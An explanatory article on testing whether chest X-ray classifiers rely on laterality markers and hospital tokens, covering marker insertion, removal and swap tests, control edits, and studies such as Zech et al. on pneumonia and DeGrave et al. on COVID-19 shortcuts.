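# Testing chest radiograph classifiers by inserting or swapping markers and hospital tokens

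## What are markers and hospital tokens, and why would a classifier use them?

A chest radiograph classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that scores a chest X-ray for one or more findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Developers train it on thousands of images with known labels, which software has often extracted from radiologists' written reports. During training, the network picks up any pattern that helps it match the labels, even if the pattern lies outside the heart and lungs. Radiographs also carry letters, symbols and printed text, which vary from hospital to hospital. If one hospital sees far more pneumonia than another, a network can raise its accuracy by recognising the lettering. Researchers can check for this by pasting lettering into an image, covering it, or swapping it between two images, and measuring how much the score changes.

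### Scores, thresholds and AUC

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks of common types on ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each network gives 14 scores per radiograph, one for each finding. A score can be read as a probability p or as its log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The network flags a finding when its score passes a threshold. Developers usually tune that threshold on data from the training hospital.

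The usual measure of such a network is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it can stay high even when the network flags images very inaccurately. When Chapagai and colleagues tested one of their networks on images from Stanford Hospital, it still ranked edema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUC above 0.82, but the share of true edema cases it flagged fell from 0.424 to 0.008. This can happen when something lowers the scores of all images from a hospital by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged but puts fewer of them above the threshold for flagging. A marker could have this effect, but so could exposure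 settings or image processing, and Chapagai and colleagues did not trace the cause.

### How markers get onto a radiograph

A marker is any letter, symbol or text on a radiograph. The most familiar is the laterality marker, usually an L or R, which identifies the patient's left or right side. Clinicians need it because they can't safely infer the side from anatomy, since some people's hearts lie on the right. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Barry, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes two cases in which unmarked chest radiographs of newborns contributed to a chest drain being placed on the wrong side, and one of the babies died.

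The traditional laterality marker is a lead letter that the technologist places in the X-ray field before the exposure. It blocks the rays, so it appears in the image. Barry and colleagues report that after their audit of a children's hospital in Adelaide, the department gave every technologist two personal sets of markers and attached spare sets without initials to the mobile X-ray machines. From then on, a lead letter without initials would be a hint that an image from that hospital was taken with a mobile machine.

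Technologists can also add the letter digitally after the exposure, and at the Adelaide hospital they usually did. Of 56 chest radiographs in the 2014 audit, 3 had a lead marker, 42 had a digital one and 11 had neither. More than half of the mobile examinations had no marker. A follow-up at the same hospital, *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Chung, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), found lead markers on 20.4% of 421 radiographs of all body parts and digital ones on 76.7%. None of the portable images met the lead-marker standard. Technologists said this was because a lead letter can be nearly as big as a premature baby, it can carry infection, and there is no time to place one in a resuscitation room. The percentages come from one children's hospital and may not hold elsewhere. But the reasons relate to how ill the patient is, so the type of marker, or its absence, can unintentionally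 carry medical information.

Scanners also add text to radiographs. The paper *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* describes "burned in" annotations that give the image's orientation, the patient's position, the time, and sometimes the patient's name. The scanner writes these annotations into the pixels before it sends the image to the archive, so there is no original without them.

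File headers don't reliably show which images contain text. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has a field for burned-in annotation, but according to DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2026), the field covers only text sufficient to identify the patient and the date. An image with a large "PORTABLE" across the top could correctly be recorded as having none. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* reports that the field can be unreliable even for identifying text. In that dataset, identifying text was masked by hand and, unlike in other public datasets, technologists' abbreviations were masked too. *VinDr-CXR*, a Vietnamese chest dataset, had all text removed from its images. Pooling public datasets therefore combines images that were marked differently and had different marks removed.

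### How lettering comes to predict disease

For some tasks, the marker is the answer. Quinsten, Umutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning*, wanted a network to tell left knees from right ones, so they cropped the L and R out of the training images to prevent it from "cheating". An L is informative about pneumonia only when its style, wording or position reveals the hospital, department or dataset the image came from. A marker that reveals the image's source in this way is called a hospital token.

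A hospital token can then serve as a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In work on radiographs, it is more convenient to use the word for the cue itself, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease.

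A marker can also indicate which maker's scanner took an image within a single hospital. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) split PadChest, a dataset from one hospital in Alicante, Spain, by scanner maker. The two makers' machines supplied almost equal numbers of training images, about 34,700 and 34,400. The first maker's images have an "R" in the corner and include 29 cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), while the second maker's include 219. The rate of pneumothorax is therefore between seven and eight times lower in images with an "R" in that corner. Pedersen and colleagues could not tell whether the network they studied used the letter or the scanner's characteristic noise.

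### Pneumonia at three institutions

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) made the problem widely known. The study used 158,323 frontal chest radiographs: 112,120 from the NIH Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The pneumonia rates were 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Mount Sinai's rate was higher partly because its patients were sicker, since most of its images were portable scans of inpatients. It was also higher partly because the hospital's labelling software counted an image as positive when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Both causes affect the labels a network is trained on, so recognising the hospital helps it predict them.

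Before anyone looks at the lungs, the odds of a pneumonia label are 0.342/0.658, or about 0.52, for a Mount Sinai image and about 0.012 for an NIH image, a ratio of roughly 43. Suppose the lungs show a patch that is five times as common with pneumonia as without it at both hospitals. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five, which gives a pneumonia probability of about 72% at Mount Sinai and 6% at NIH. Adjusting the score for the hospital is therefore correct for this pool of images, but the same adjustment has no basis at a third hospital.

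Zech and colleagues also measured how well the hospital alone predicts the pneumonia label. A model that ignored the image and ranked each radiograph by its hospital's average pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test images. An AUC near this value follows from the counts in the full dataset, where Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with a pneumonia label and 20% of those without. In a random pair of one positive and one negative image, the probability is about 0.73 that the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, in which case the model ranks them correctly. The probability is about 0.25 that both come from the same hospital and tie. Counting ties as half gives 0.73 + 0.13, or about 0.86.

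Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. It scored 0.931 on the pooled test images from the two hospitals, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana. They thought the pooled score was so high probably because the network had adjusted to each hospital's disease rate. That is a reasonable reading, but these four numbers do not establish it. A network trained only on Mount Sinai images, which had no chance to learn the NIH rate, also scored higher on the pooled images (0.862) than on either hospital's images alone (0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.717 for NIH).

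Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled the pneumonia rate at each hospital. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every cohort, varying only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. They then trained a network on each cohort and tested it internally, on new images from the same two hospitals, and externally, on images from Indiana.

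| Cohort | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai Mild | 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH Mild | 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH Severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the balanced cohort, the hospital does not predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well at Indiana as on internal test images. In the Mount Sinai Severe cohort, ranking images by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. The network trained on that cohort had an internal AUC 0.16 higher than the balanced network's, but its AUC at Indiana was no higher. The gap between internal and external AUC was statistically significant in all four unbalanced cohorts. Imbalance may also have lowered AUC at Indiana, but this is less certain because Indiana had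 only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) and the Mount Sinai Severe network (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

### What the 2018 study left untested

So the pneumonia networks used information about which hospital an image came from, but the evidence for how they recognised the hospital is weaker than commonly believed. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. A network in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later distinguished four public datasets almost as accurately. Heatmaps, which colour the regions that contribute most to an output, highlighted the metal laterality markers in the corners of NIH images, although most other regions also indicated the hospital.

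Those heatmaps come from the network that identified hospitals, not the one that predicted pneumonia. Zech and colleagues showed that markers can identify a hospital and that information about the hospital helps networks predict pneumonia. They did not measure how much the pneumonia score relies on markers, because they did not remove, insert or swap markers and check whether the score changed.

Later retellings filled this gap without new evidence. In their shortcut paper, Geirhos and colleagues gave the metal token as an example of how the network might identify hospitals, and added that it predicted reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia. A slide in Palepu and Beam's *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* reads, more bluntly, "Looks at hospital token, not lung". In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the shortcut paper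 by three of the same researchers, the classifier "only looked at token types". It cannot have looked only at token types, because every image within Mount Sinai comes from the same hospital and the jointly trained network still reached 0.805 there. Differences between departments may have helped it, but it also reached 0.815 at Indiana, whose images it had never seen.

In a blog post the same year, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech showed heatmaps from a network that predicted disease. In one image of an enlarged heart, the heart, the word "PORTABLE" and the L beside the patient all counted towards the diagnosis. Technologists bring a portable machine to patients too sick to leave their beds, so the word is associated with illness, and that association would probably hold at other hospitals. The post shows only a handful of examples, and each coloured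 square also covers some of the surrounding image. The heatmaps also don't show how far the score would fall if the word were removed. Researchers later ran direct tests on COVID-19 classifiers, including tests at the University of Washington that found reliance on text markers.

A classifier can detect a marker without relying on it, and the two are still hard to tell apart. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined attention heads, the components of a vision transformer that determine which parts of an image it draws on. In 123 of 200 chest radiographs, one head fixed on the top-left corner, where text often appears. The network had been trained on everyday photographs and never on X-rays, so it cannot have learned to do this by linking lettering to disease. When they switched off the same head in a chest X-ray classifier, the diagnosis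 changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had fixed on the corner and in 5.2% of the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information, but the figures fit equally well with a classifier that detects the text and makes little use of it. They also painted over the corner text, but then measured the head's attention, not whether the diagnosis changed.

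## How is a marker test carried out, and what controls does it need?

A marker test runs the same classifier on a radiograph and on a copy whose marker has been edited. The result for that image is the classifier's output for the edited copy minus its output for the original, both in log odds. The classifier and the patient's anatomy stay the same, so the edit must have caused any change in the score. But the edit can also leave seams, blur the marker's letter or alter the brightness of the whole image. Control edits measure how much of the change these side effects explain.

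| Test | Edit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Add a marker to an image that has none | f(x with marker) − f(x) |
| Removal | Cover the marker or fill it in | f(x without marker) − f(x) |
| Swap | Exchange the markers of images x and y | f(x with y's marker) − f(x), and f(y with x's marker) − f(y) |
| Relocation | Move the marker within its own image | f(x with marker moved) − f(x) |
| Marker-alone | Blank out everything except the marker | f(marker alone) against f(x) |

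An insertion test works best on images without a marker, because adding a second L marker makes a radiograph unlike most of the training images. Palepu and Beam ran a version of this test with invented symbols. They stamped the symbol that stood for a disease onto Stanford radiographs labelled as free of that disease.

A removal test starts with an image that already contains a marker. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, a study of classifiers for everyday photographs, write the effect with the opposite sign, as the score with the cue minus the score without it, so a positive number means that the cue supported the prediction. They discard image pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content or left conspicuous traces, and a marker test needs the same checks. They also discard pairs in which the score barely moved, because they study how a cue's influence spreads through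 a network and need cues that have some. A marker test can't discard those pairs, because they are evidence that a classifier ignores markers, and leaving them out would exaggerate reliance.

However carefully a marker is removed, its absence can itself be a sign that the patient is very ill, as with the Adelaide hospital's mobile examinations. Removal could therefore raise the score even if the lettering had no effect. A swap avoids this problem because both images still have a marker.

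Moving a marker within an image separates the effect of its position from that of its shape. If one hospital puts its R at the top left and another puts it lower down, moving the letter shows whether position alone shifts the score. The same test works for anatomy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, moved a patient's shoulders and collarbones to the top corners of the radiograph, because shoulders sat at different heights in the study's two groups of images.

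"Marker-alone test" can refer to two experiments. A tester can run an existing classifier on an image in which only the marker remains, or train a new network on markers and see how well it predicts the disease. The second experiment measures how much information the markers contain, which may be far more than the existing classifier uses. *Mask of Truth* includes both kinds of experiment, with the lungs as the region of interest. Networks trained and tested on PadChest images with a box over the lungs still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, so there is plenty of information outside the lungs. Networks trained on whole images also did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they hid everything else. This second result is harder to interpret, because a pair of lungs on a blank background looks nothing like a training image, and the blank area may have distorted the scores.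 Running an existing classifier on a lone marker against a blank background has the same problem.

### One swap, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a pneumonia classifier uses the markers of hospital A, where pneumonia is common, and hospital B, where it is rare. The tester takes one radiograph from each hospital, choosing images the classifier was not trained on. Both should show the same view of the chest and, if possible, have the same letter on the marker, so that the swap does not change an R to an L. The diagnoses can differ because the test compares each image with its own edited copy.

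The tester should choose the pairs before running the classifier, to avoid the temptation to keep those with striking results. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) provides a good example, although it swapped whole radiographs rather than markers. The researchers drew the replacement images at random before running any system on them, and gave every system the same replacements. They also repeated the analysis on cases where the replacement had the same view as the original.

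The tester next draws a box around every marker in both images, including technologists' initials and words such as "PORTABLE". Markers are easy to miss. Chung and colleagues found both a lead marker and a digital one on 8 of their 421 radiographs, and swapping only one of them leaves the other as a clue to the original hospital. The box needs a small margin because image processing can leave a halo around a marker, but it should not reach the lungs.

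The tester then resizes each marker to fit its new image. Suppose the radiograph from hospital A is 3,000 pixels wide with a marker 150 pixels across, and the one from hospital B is 1,000 pixels wide. The marker takes up 5% of the width at A, so it must shrink to 50 pixels to take up 5% at B. Without resizing, it would take up 15%. The tester also adjusts the brightness of the patch around the letter until its edge matches the neighbouring pixels. Adjusting the letter as well could remove a difference that reveals the hospital, for example if A's letters are white and B's are grey.

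In a swap, the tester usually puts each marker where the other one was. If the two hospitals put their markers in different corners, this tests the marker's style but not its position. To test both together, the tester can instead keep each marker in the corner it had in its original image and fill in the spot where the other marker was.

Each image then goes through the classifier's own preprocessing, which typically shrinks it, sometimes crops it and rescales its pixel values. At a common input width of 224 pixels, the marker in this example ends up about 11 pixels across. A marker pasted in after the shrinking would be sharper than any letter that had shrunk along with its image. Cropping can also cut the marker off entirely, in which case the shift is close to zero only because the classifier never received the marker.

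Rescaling is a less obvious source of error. Some programs stretch each image so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1. Suppose the pixels in an unmarked image range from 0 to 200, and the tester inserts a letter with the value 255. A patch of lung with the value 100 is rescaled to 0.50 without the letter and 0.39 with it. The whole chest becomes darker, which may change the score even if the classifier does not use the letter.

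Finally, the tester records four outputs, one for each original and one for each edited image. Suppose the log odds of pneumonia fall from −0.40 to −1.10 for the image from A and rise from −3.00 to −2.20 for the image from B, which are shifts of −0.70 and +0.80. We would expect opposite signs if A's marker raises the score relative to B's, whereas a seam or a blur would more likely push both scores the same way. To estimate these effects roughly, let t be the effect of exchanging the markers and e the effect of editing, and assume that each is equally large in both images. Then −t + e = −0.70 and t + e = 0.80, so t = 0.75 and e = 0.05. Real images will not fit this model exactly, since the same marker can have different effects on different radiographs. A tester therefore needs many pairs, as well as control edits to measure e directly.

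### What a digital paste can miss about a lead marker

Digital markers are easy to imitate because software draws them. A lead marker is harder to imitate because some X-rays scattered inside the patient still reach the detector behind it, and its edges blur a little, as bone edges do.

The marker then goes through the same image processing as the rest of the radiograph. *Principles of image processing in digital chest radiography* describes the usual methods, from unsharp masking to filters that treat coarse and fine structures separately. Unsharp masking exaggerates the difference between each pixel and its surroundings, and at an abrupt border it overshoots, leaving a dark rim beside a bright object. *Automatic detection of image sharpening in maxillofacial radiology* shows such rims around fillings, crowns and implants in dental images. *Medical physics 3.0 versus 1.0*, a case study of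 a faulty radiograph, reports similar artifacts along the skin and the dense outer layer of the bones. The edge of a lead letter is about as abrupt as the edge of a metal crown, so it should often acquire a rim too, which a letter typed onto the finished image lacks.

Cutting a real marker out of another radiograph also copies the thin rim of processed image around it, if the cut-out is wide enough. In a swap between hospitals, the rim was processed by the other hospital, whose processing may differ from that in the rest of the picture. The swap can therefore transfer two cues at once, the letter and the rim. Repeating the swap with a tight cut-out would show whether the rim affects the classifier's output.

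If a classifier relies on some feature of lead markers that the pasted marker lacks, an insertion test will shift the score only slightly, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores markers. A crude paste can cause the opposite error if it shifts the score because it looks unlike anything in the training data. The tester therefore needs to know which kind of marker each hospital uses, and official guidance does not reliably show this. SCoR, the professional body for British radiographers, says in *Use of anatomical side markers*, reaffirmed in 2024, that best practice is to have the marker in the X-ray beam for all images, but most markers at the Adelaide hospital were digital.

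### What each control edit rules out

The simplest control is to cut a marker out and paste it back into the same image. The lettering, its position and the hospital stay the same, so any shift in the classifier's output comes from the editing. The marker has to go through everything that a swapped marker goes through, including the shrinking, the brightness adjustment and any smoothing of the edges. Otherwise, copying the same pixels back to the same place leaves the image identical, and the shift is zero by construction. The seams left by pasting may also affect recognition. *When Pigs Fly* (2021), a study of how people and networks recognise objects in everyday scenes, found that a fitting background helped less when the researchers had pasted the object into it than when the scene was natural, and it lists unnatural boundaries among the possible causes.

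To test how a classifier responds to an unfamiliar marker, which pasting a marker back does not show, the tester swaps markers between two images from the same hospital. Each image receives another patient's marker, which still indicates the same hospital. If these swaps change the score as much as swaps between hospitals do, the classifier is responding to the replacement and not to the hospital. The two images should also come from the same department, since a portable machine on a ward may have its own markers.

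This control can change the conclusion a great deal. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested how much networks use the background to recognise objects in everyday photographs. One widely used network classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, but only 76.3% when each object was pasted onto a background from a random class of object. Accuracy fell to 82.3% even when the new background came from the same class, such as a dog on another dog's background. So only 6 points of the 20-point drop measure the effect of the background's class. The other 14 come from the pasting and from losing whatever was specific to the original background.

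Moving random patches of the same size between the two images tests whether any edit of that size would shift the score. DeGrave and colleagues compared their marker swaps with 1,000 such patches. The choice of patches affects how strict the comparison is. Swapping one piece of empty background for another has almost no effect on the score, so a set of mostly empty patches makes any marker look important. A patch that contains part of a lung can change the score for valid medical reasons, so including many of these patches would hide a real marker effect. Patches from the edges of the image, where markers usually lie, seem the fairest comparison.

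The last control replaces the marker with a meaningless symbol. It shows whether any bright object in that spot would have moved the score, including through the rescaling problem described above. The tester can draw a shape that no hospital uses, with the same size and brightness as the letter, or can scramble the letter itself. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026), which concerns networks that detect faces in everyday objects, describes scrambling a region by dividing it into an 8×8 grid and shuffling the 64 tiles. This keeps nearly all the pixel values and destroys the shape. Markers are small, so they need a coarser grid. On a marker that is 11 pixels across after the image is shrunk, each tile would be about 1.4 pixels wide, and the shrinking would blur the tiles into grey. A 3×3 grid, with tiles nearly 4 pixels wide, would survive better.

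If the scrambled letter shifts the score as much as the intact one, the classifier is not recognizing the letter, but it may still rely on the marker. In the PadChest images, where an "R" in the corner is associated with a lower rate of collapsed lung, a classifier could detect anything bright in that corner, and a star would then shift the score as much as an R. To interpret a shift caused by a meaningless symbol, a tester first has to know whether the hospitals differ in the style of their markers or in whether their images have markers at all.

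### Why a grey box is a poor way to remove a marker

Removing a marker means putting something else in its place. A plain box adds a new object to the image, with four straight edges and a uniform brightness that rarely occurs in a radiograph. If the people who prepared a dataset hid text under boxes, a box may also reveal which dataset an image came from.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16×16-pixel squares in everyday photographs and recorded when a classifier's predicted class changed. A convolutional network soon changed its predictions, even when they blacked out the least important squares first. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which look more like a pattern of black squares than like anything in the photographs. When they hid regions to work out which parts of an image the network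 relied on, the results for different fill colours agreed with each other hardly more than random results would.

A marker test hides much less of the image than Jain and colleagues' experiments did, where the clearest failures came after many squares had been removed. One 16×16 square covers about 0.5% of a 224×224-pixel image. A single box over a marker probably causes less bias, but their results don't show how much less. A tester can measure the bias by placing an identical box on an empty corner of the same radiograph.

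Jain and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first, training the network on images with missing squares, made the convolutional network much more stable. This helps a developer who is still building a classifier, but it does little for a tester, because the retrained network is a different classifier and may rely on markers to a different degree. The second remedy works only for vision transformers, which cut the image into squares and process them as separate items. The tester can leave out the squares that contain the marker without replacing them, and the researchers found that predictions then stayed much more stable. A marker 11 pixels across can straddle up to four squares, or 2% of the image, so leaving them out also removes some of the marker's surroundings.

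For other networks, the usual alternative is inpainting, which fills the hole with plausible texture based on the surrounding pixels. This avoids the hard edges and flat colour of a box. Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched to it after finding that a grey patch over corner text attracted the network's attention. Where the surroundings are nearly uniform, a simpler fill can be enough. In *DDxBasis* (2026), a chest classifier's AUC was 0.046 higher when a film's rotation agreed with its usual link to disease than when it contradicted that link. The researchers suspected the black corners of the films and filled them with the brightness of the film's border. The black area fell from 4.6% of the film to 0.2%, but the AUC gap remained, at 0.051, so they concluded that other content of those films was responsible. Measuring the black area is worth copying, because without it an unchanged result could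 mean that the removal had failed.

Inpainting can itself go wrong. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, built a tool that finds text on radiographs and fills it in. It removed all the text from 88.5% of test images, and another 8.9% had none to remove. Some or all of the text remained in 2.7%. In 0.47%, the tool painted over part of the lungs because it had mistaken jewellery or metal on clothing for text. At these rates, a removal test on 1,000 radiographs would leave text in about 27 images and alter the lungs in about 5. Though few, the images with altered lungs could produce some of the largest changes in the classifier's output, so someone should inspect the images with the largest changes.

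Selby and colleagues also ran a kind of removal test. They trained classifiers to identify the projection of a frontal radiograph, which is whether the rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. A classifier trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when they removed the text. This is consistent with the classifier relying on text, which would be unsurprising because the text on a radiograph sometimes names the projection. But filling in the area where the text had been could also have caused part of the drop. Classifiers trained on images without text did well whether the text was hidden by inpainting or under black boxes, but their training images had been edited, so their results don't show whether the editing affected the original classifier. Inpainting an empty patch of each image and running the original classifier again would separate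 the two explanations.

### Covered labels on arm and hand radiographs

The best-known experiment with covered markers used bone radiographs rather than chest radiographs. Paul Yi and colleagues published it in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2021 as *Deep Learning Algorithms for Interpretation of Upper Extremity Radiographs*. They trained networks to tell normal from abnormal images, using 40,561 radiographs of the upper limb from MURA, a public collection from Stanford. The covered markers were laterality markers and technologists' initials.

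Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes three networks of the same design, each trained on a different version of the images. The AUC was 0.844 for the network trained on the original images, 0.857 for the one trained on images with a black box over each label, and 0.638 for the one trained on labels alone. A radiologist inspected heatmaps for 500 test images per network. The heatmaps emphasised the labels in 89% of cases with the original images, and bones and other anatomy in 91% of cases when the labels were covered.

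The AUC of 0.638 is the most informative because it shows that the labels alone predict abnormality better than chance. The other two AUCs are harder to reconcile with the heatmaps. If the first network had depended heavily on these labels, a network trained without them would probably have done worse on images from the same collection, but it did slightly better. Perhaps the labels added little to the information in the bones, or perhaps they interfered with the first network's training. The difference between 0.844 and 0.857 was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but with only one network per version, it is hard to tell how much of it comes from chance differences between training runs.

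Each of the three AUCs comes from a different network, so none of them measures reliance, defined as f(x edited) − f(x). A removal test would take the network trained on the original images and run it on the covered ones. The black boxes would also complicate that test, because a box that fits its label still shows the label's position and size.

According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021), Yi and colleagues could not determine which aspect of the labels was linked to abnormality. It could have been the technologists' initials, for instance, if some technologists worked mainly in the emergency department and so took more images of fractures. It could also have been the letter's style or position. Swapping the initials between two images while leaving the L or R in place would test the effect of the initials, and moving the whole label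 would test the effect of position.

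## What have marker tests found in real classifiers?

In 2020, DeGrave and colleagues swapped laterality markers on chest radiographs and measured how much the scores of trained COVID-19 classifiers changed. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes the study again, along with its supplement, which repeats the swap on more images.

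### Two datasets that gave the answer away

Early in the pandemic, many groups built training sets by taking images of COVID-19 from one source and images without it from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design in their Dataset I, which combined 112,120 radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center, none with COVID-19, and 408 from GitHub-COVID, an online collection of images from scientific papers and websites. Of those 408, 312 showed COVID-19. A classifier that could only tell which collection an image came from would reach an AUC of 0.9996, because only 96 of the 112,216 negative images come from the same collection as the positive ones.

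A classifier could reach a perfect AUC of 1 on Dataset II by recognising which collection each image came from. All 96,270 negative images come from PadChest, and all 1,596 positive ones come from BIMCV-COVID-19+. Dataset II looked fairer because the same research team published both collections, using images from the same region of Spain, but PadChest covers a single hospital and a different period.

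The main classifier was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers. The researchers started from a version trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on radiographs, with one output for COVID-19 and one for each of the 14 findings in the NIH dataset. They did this five times per dataset, each time with a different random split.

The networks trained on Dataset I had an average AUC of 0.992 on new images from Dataset I and 0.76 on images from Dataset II. Those trained on Dataset II scored 0.995 on Dataset II and 0.70 on Dataset I. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first group's advantage over guessing was 47% smaller on the other dataset, and the second group's was 60% smaller. Nine other architectures, three of them designed for COVID-19, also did much worse on outside data.

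Something other than shortcuts could also cause such a drop. Images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the positive patients may have had clear lungs. The researchers therefore trained new networks on Dataset II, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, with an AUC of 0.973 on Dataset II and 0.74 on the other dataset. This makes shortcuts the more likely explanation, but doesn't show which ones the networks used.

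### Swapping one pair of markers

Heatmaps from these classifiers often highlighted the laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative collections. The researchers therefore swapped the markers between one positive and one negative radiograph. They also moved the shoulders up in two other negative images, because shoulders sat higher in the positive images.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Shift | Probability before | Probability after |
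|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Shoulders moved, first image | −11.24 | −4.77 | +6.47 | 0.001% | 0.8% |
| Shoulders moved, second image | −8.75 | −3.33 | +5.42 | 0.02% | 3.5% |

A shift of s in log odds multiplies the odds by e to the power s. The marker swap therefore divided the positive image's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 and multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million. Neither image changed class at a threshold of 0.5, because the positive image's predicted probability stayed at almost 99% and the negative image's rose to just below the threshold. The flip rate alone would show no effect for this pair.

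The factor of a million also partly reflects how extreme the classifier's original score was. It had put the chance of COVID-19 in the negative image at about one in a million, which is more certainty than any chest radiograph can justify. The final score matters more. With a new marker and the same lungs, the classifier went from near certainty that the image was negative to about even odds.

To compare these shifts with those from their 1,000 random patch swaps, the researchers computed an empirical p-value for each image:

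p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of random edits, and r is the number that moved the score further than the marker did in the same direction. Adding one to both numbers counts the marker swap as one of the edits. If the marker were not special, its swap would be equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,001 edits, and p is the chance that it would rank at least as high as it did. p is never zero, which is right because 1,000 random edits cannot rule out a larger effect.

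For the positive image, the reported p is 9.99 × 10⁻⁴, or 1/1,001, which means that no random patch lowered the score as much as the marker did (r = 0). For the negative image, p is 5.00 × 10⁻³, or 5/1,001, which means that four random patches raised the score by more than 13.85 (r = 4). That is surprising for an edit the size of a letter. These patches may have contained part of the marker, since the published method does not mention excluding patches that overlapped it. They may also have contained another feature by which the classifier recognised the positive collection.

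### What the random patches leave open

In these two images, changing the marker affected the classifier's output more than changing almost any other patch of the same size. The comparison doesn't show why. The classifier may have associated the new marker with the other collection, or it may have responded to the absence of the familiar marker, in which case any unfamiliar letter would have had the same effect.

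Opposite shifts in the two images' scores usually count against such an explanation, but they are weaker evidence here because one score started very high and the other very low. An edit that only destroys evidence the classifier was using will tend to lower a very high score and raise a very low one. DeGrave and colleagues expected this kind of drift in another experiment, in which they hid random pixels in images the classifier had scored as negative.

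The simple model from the previous section assumes that the marker effect t and the editing effect e are each the same size in both images, which gives t = 9.74 and e = 4.11. Editing alone would then have multiplied both images' odds of COVID-19 by about 60. It is more likely that the effects differed between the two images, but the study didn't paste each marker back or swap markers within a collection, the two controls needed to check this.

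The classifier relies on the marker under either explanation. If it recognises the style of the COVID-19 collection, a hospital that uses similar letters will get false alarms. If it instead reacts to the loss of a familiar marker, scores could move towards the middle of the range at any hospital with a different marker style.

A single pair could also be a fluke, so in the supplement the researchers repeat the test on 20 images. They drew 10 positive and 10 negative radiographs at random from the images in Dataset II that had markers, and gave each a marker from the opposite collection. In all 20, the swap changed the score more than random patches did on average. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size and checks whether they favour one side, gave a statistic of 0 because all the differences pointed the same way. The reported p-value, 8.86 × 10⁻⁵, is the lowest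 that the test's usual approximation can give for 20 pairs.

This is good evidence that the first pair's result was not due to chance, but weaker evidence that markers have an unusually large effect, because it is much easier to exceed the patches' average shift than their individual shifts. The researchers averaged the shifts before taking the magnitude, so patches that raised the score cancelled out patches that lowered it. A marker swap could exceed that average even if a few hundred of the 1,000 patches had larger effects. Counting r separately for each of the 20 images would have avoided this problem.

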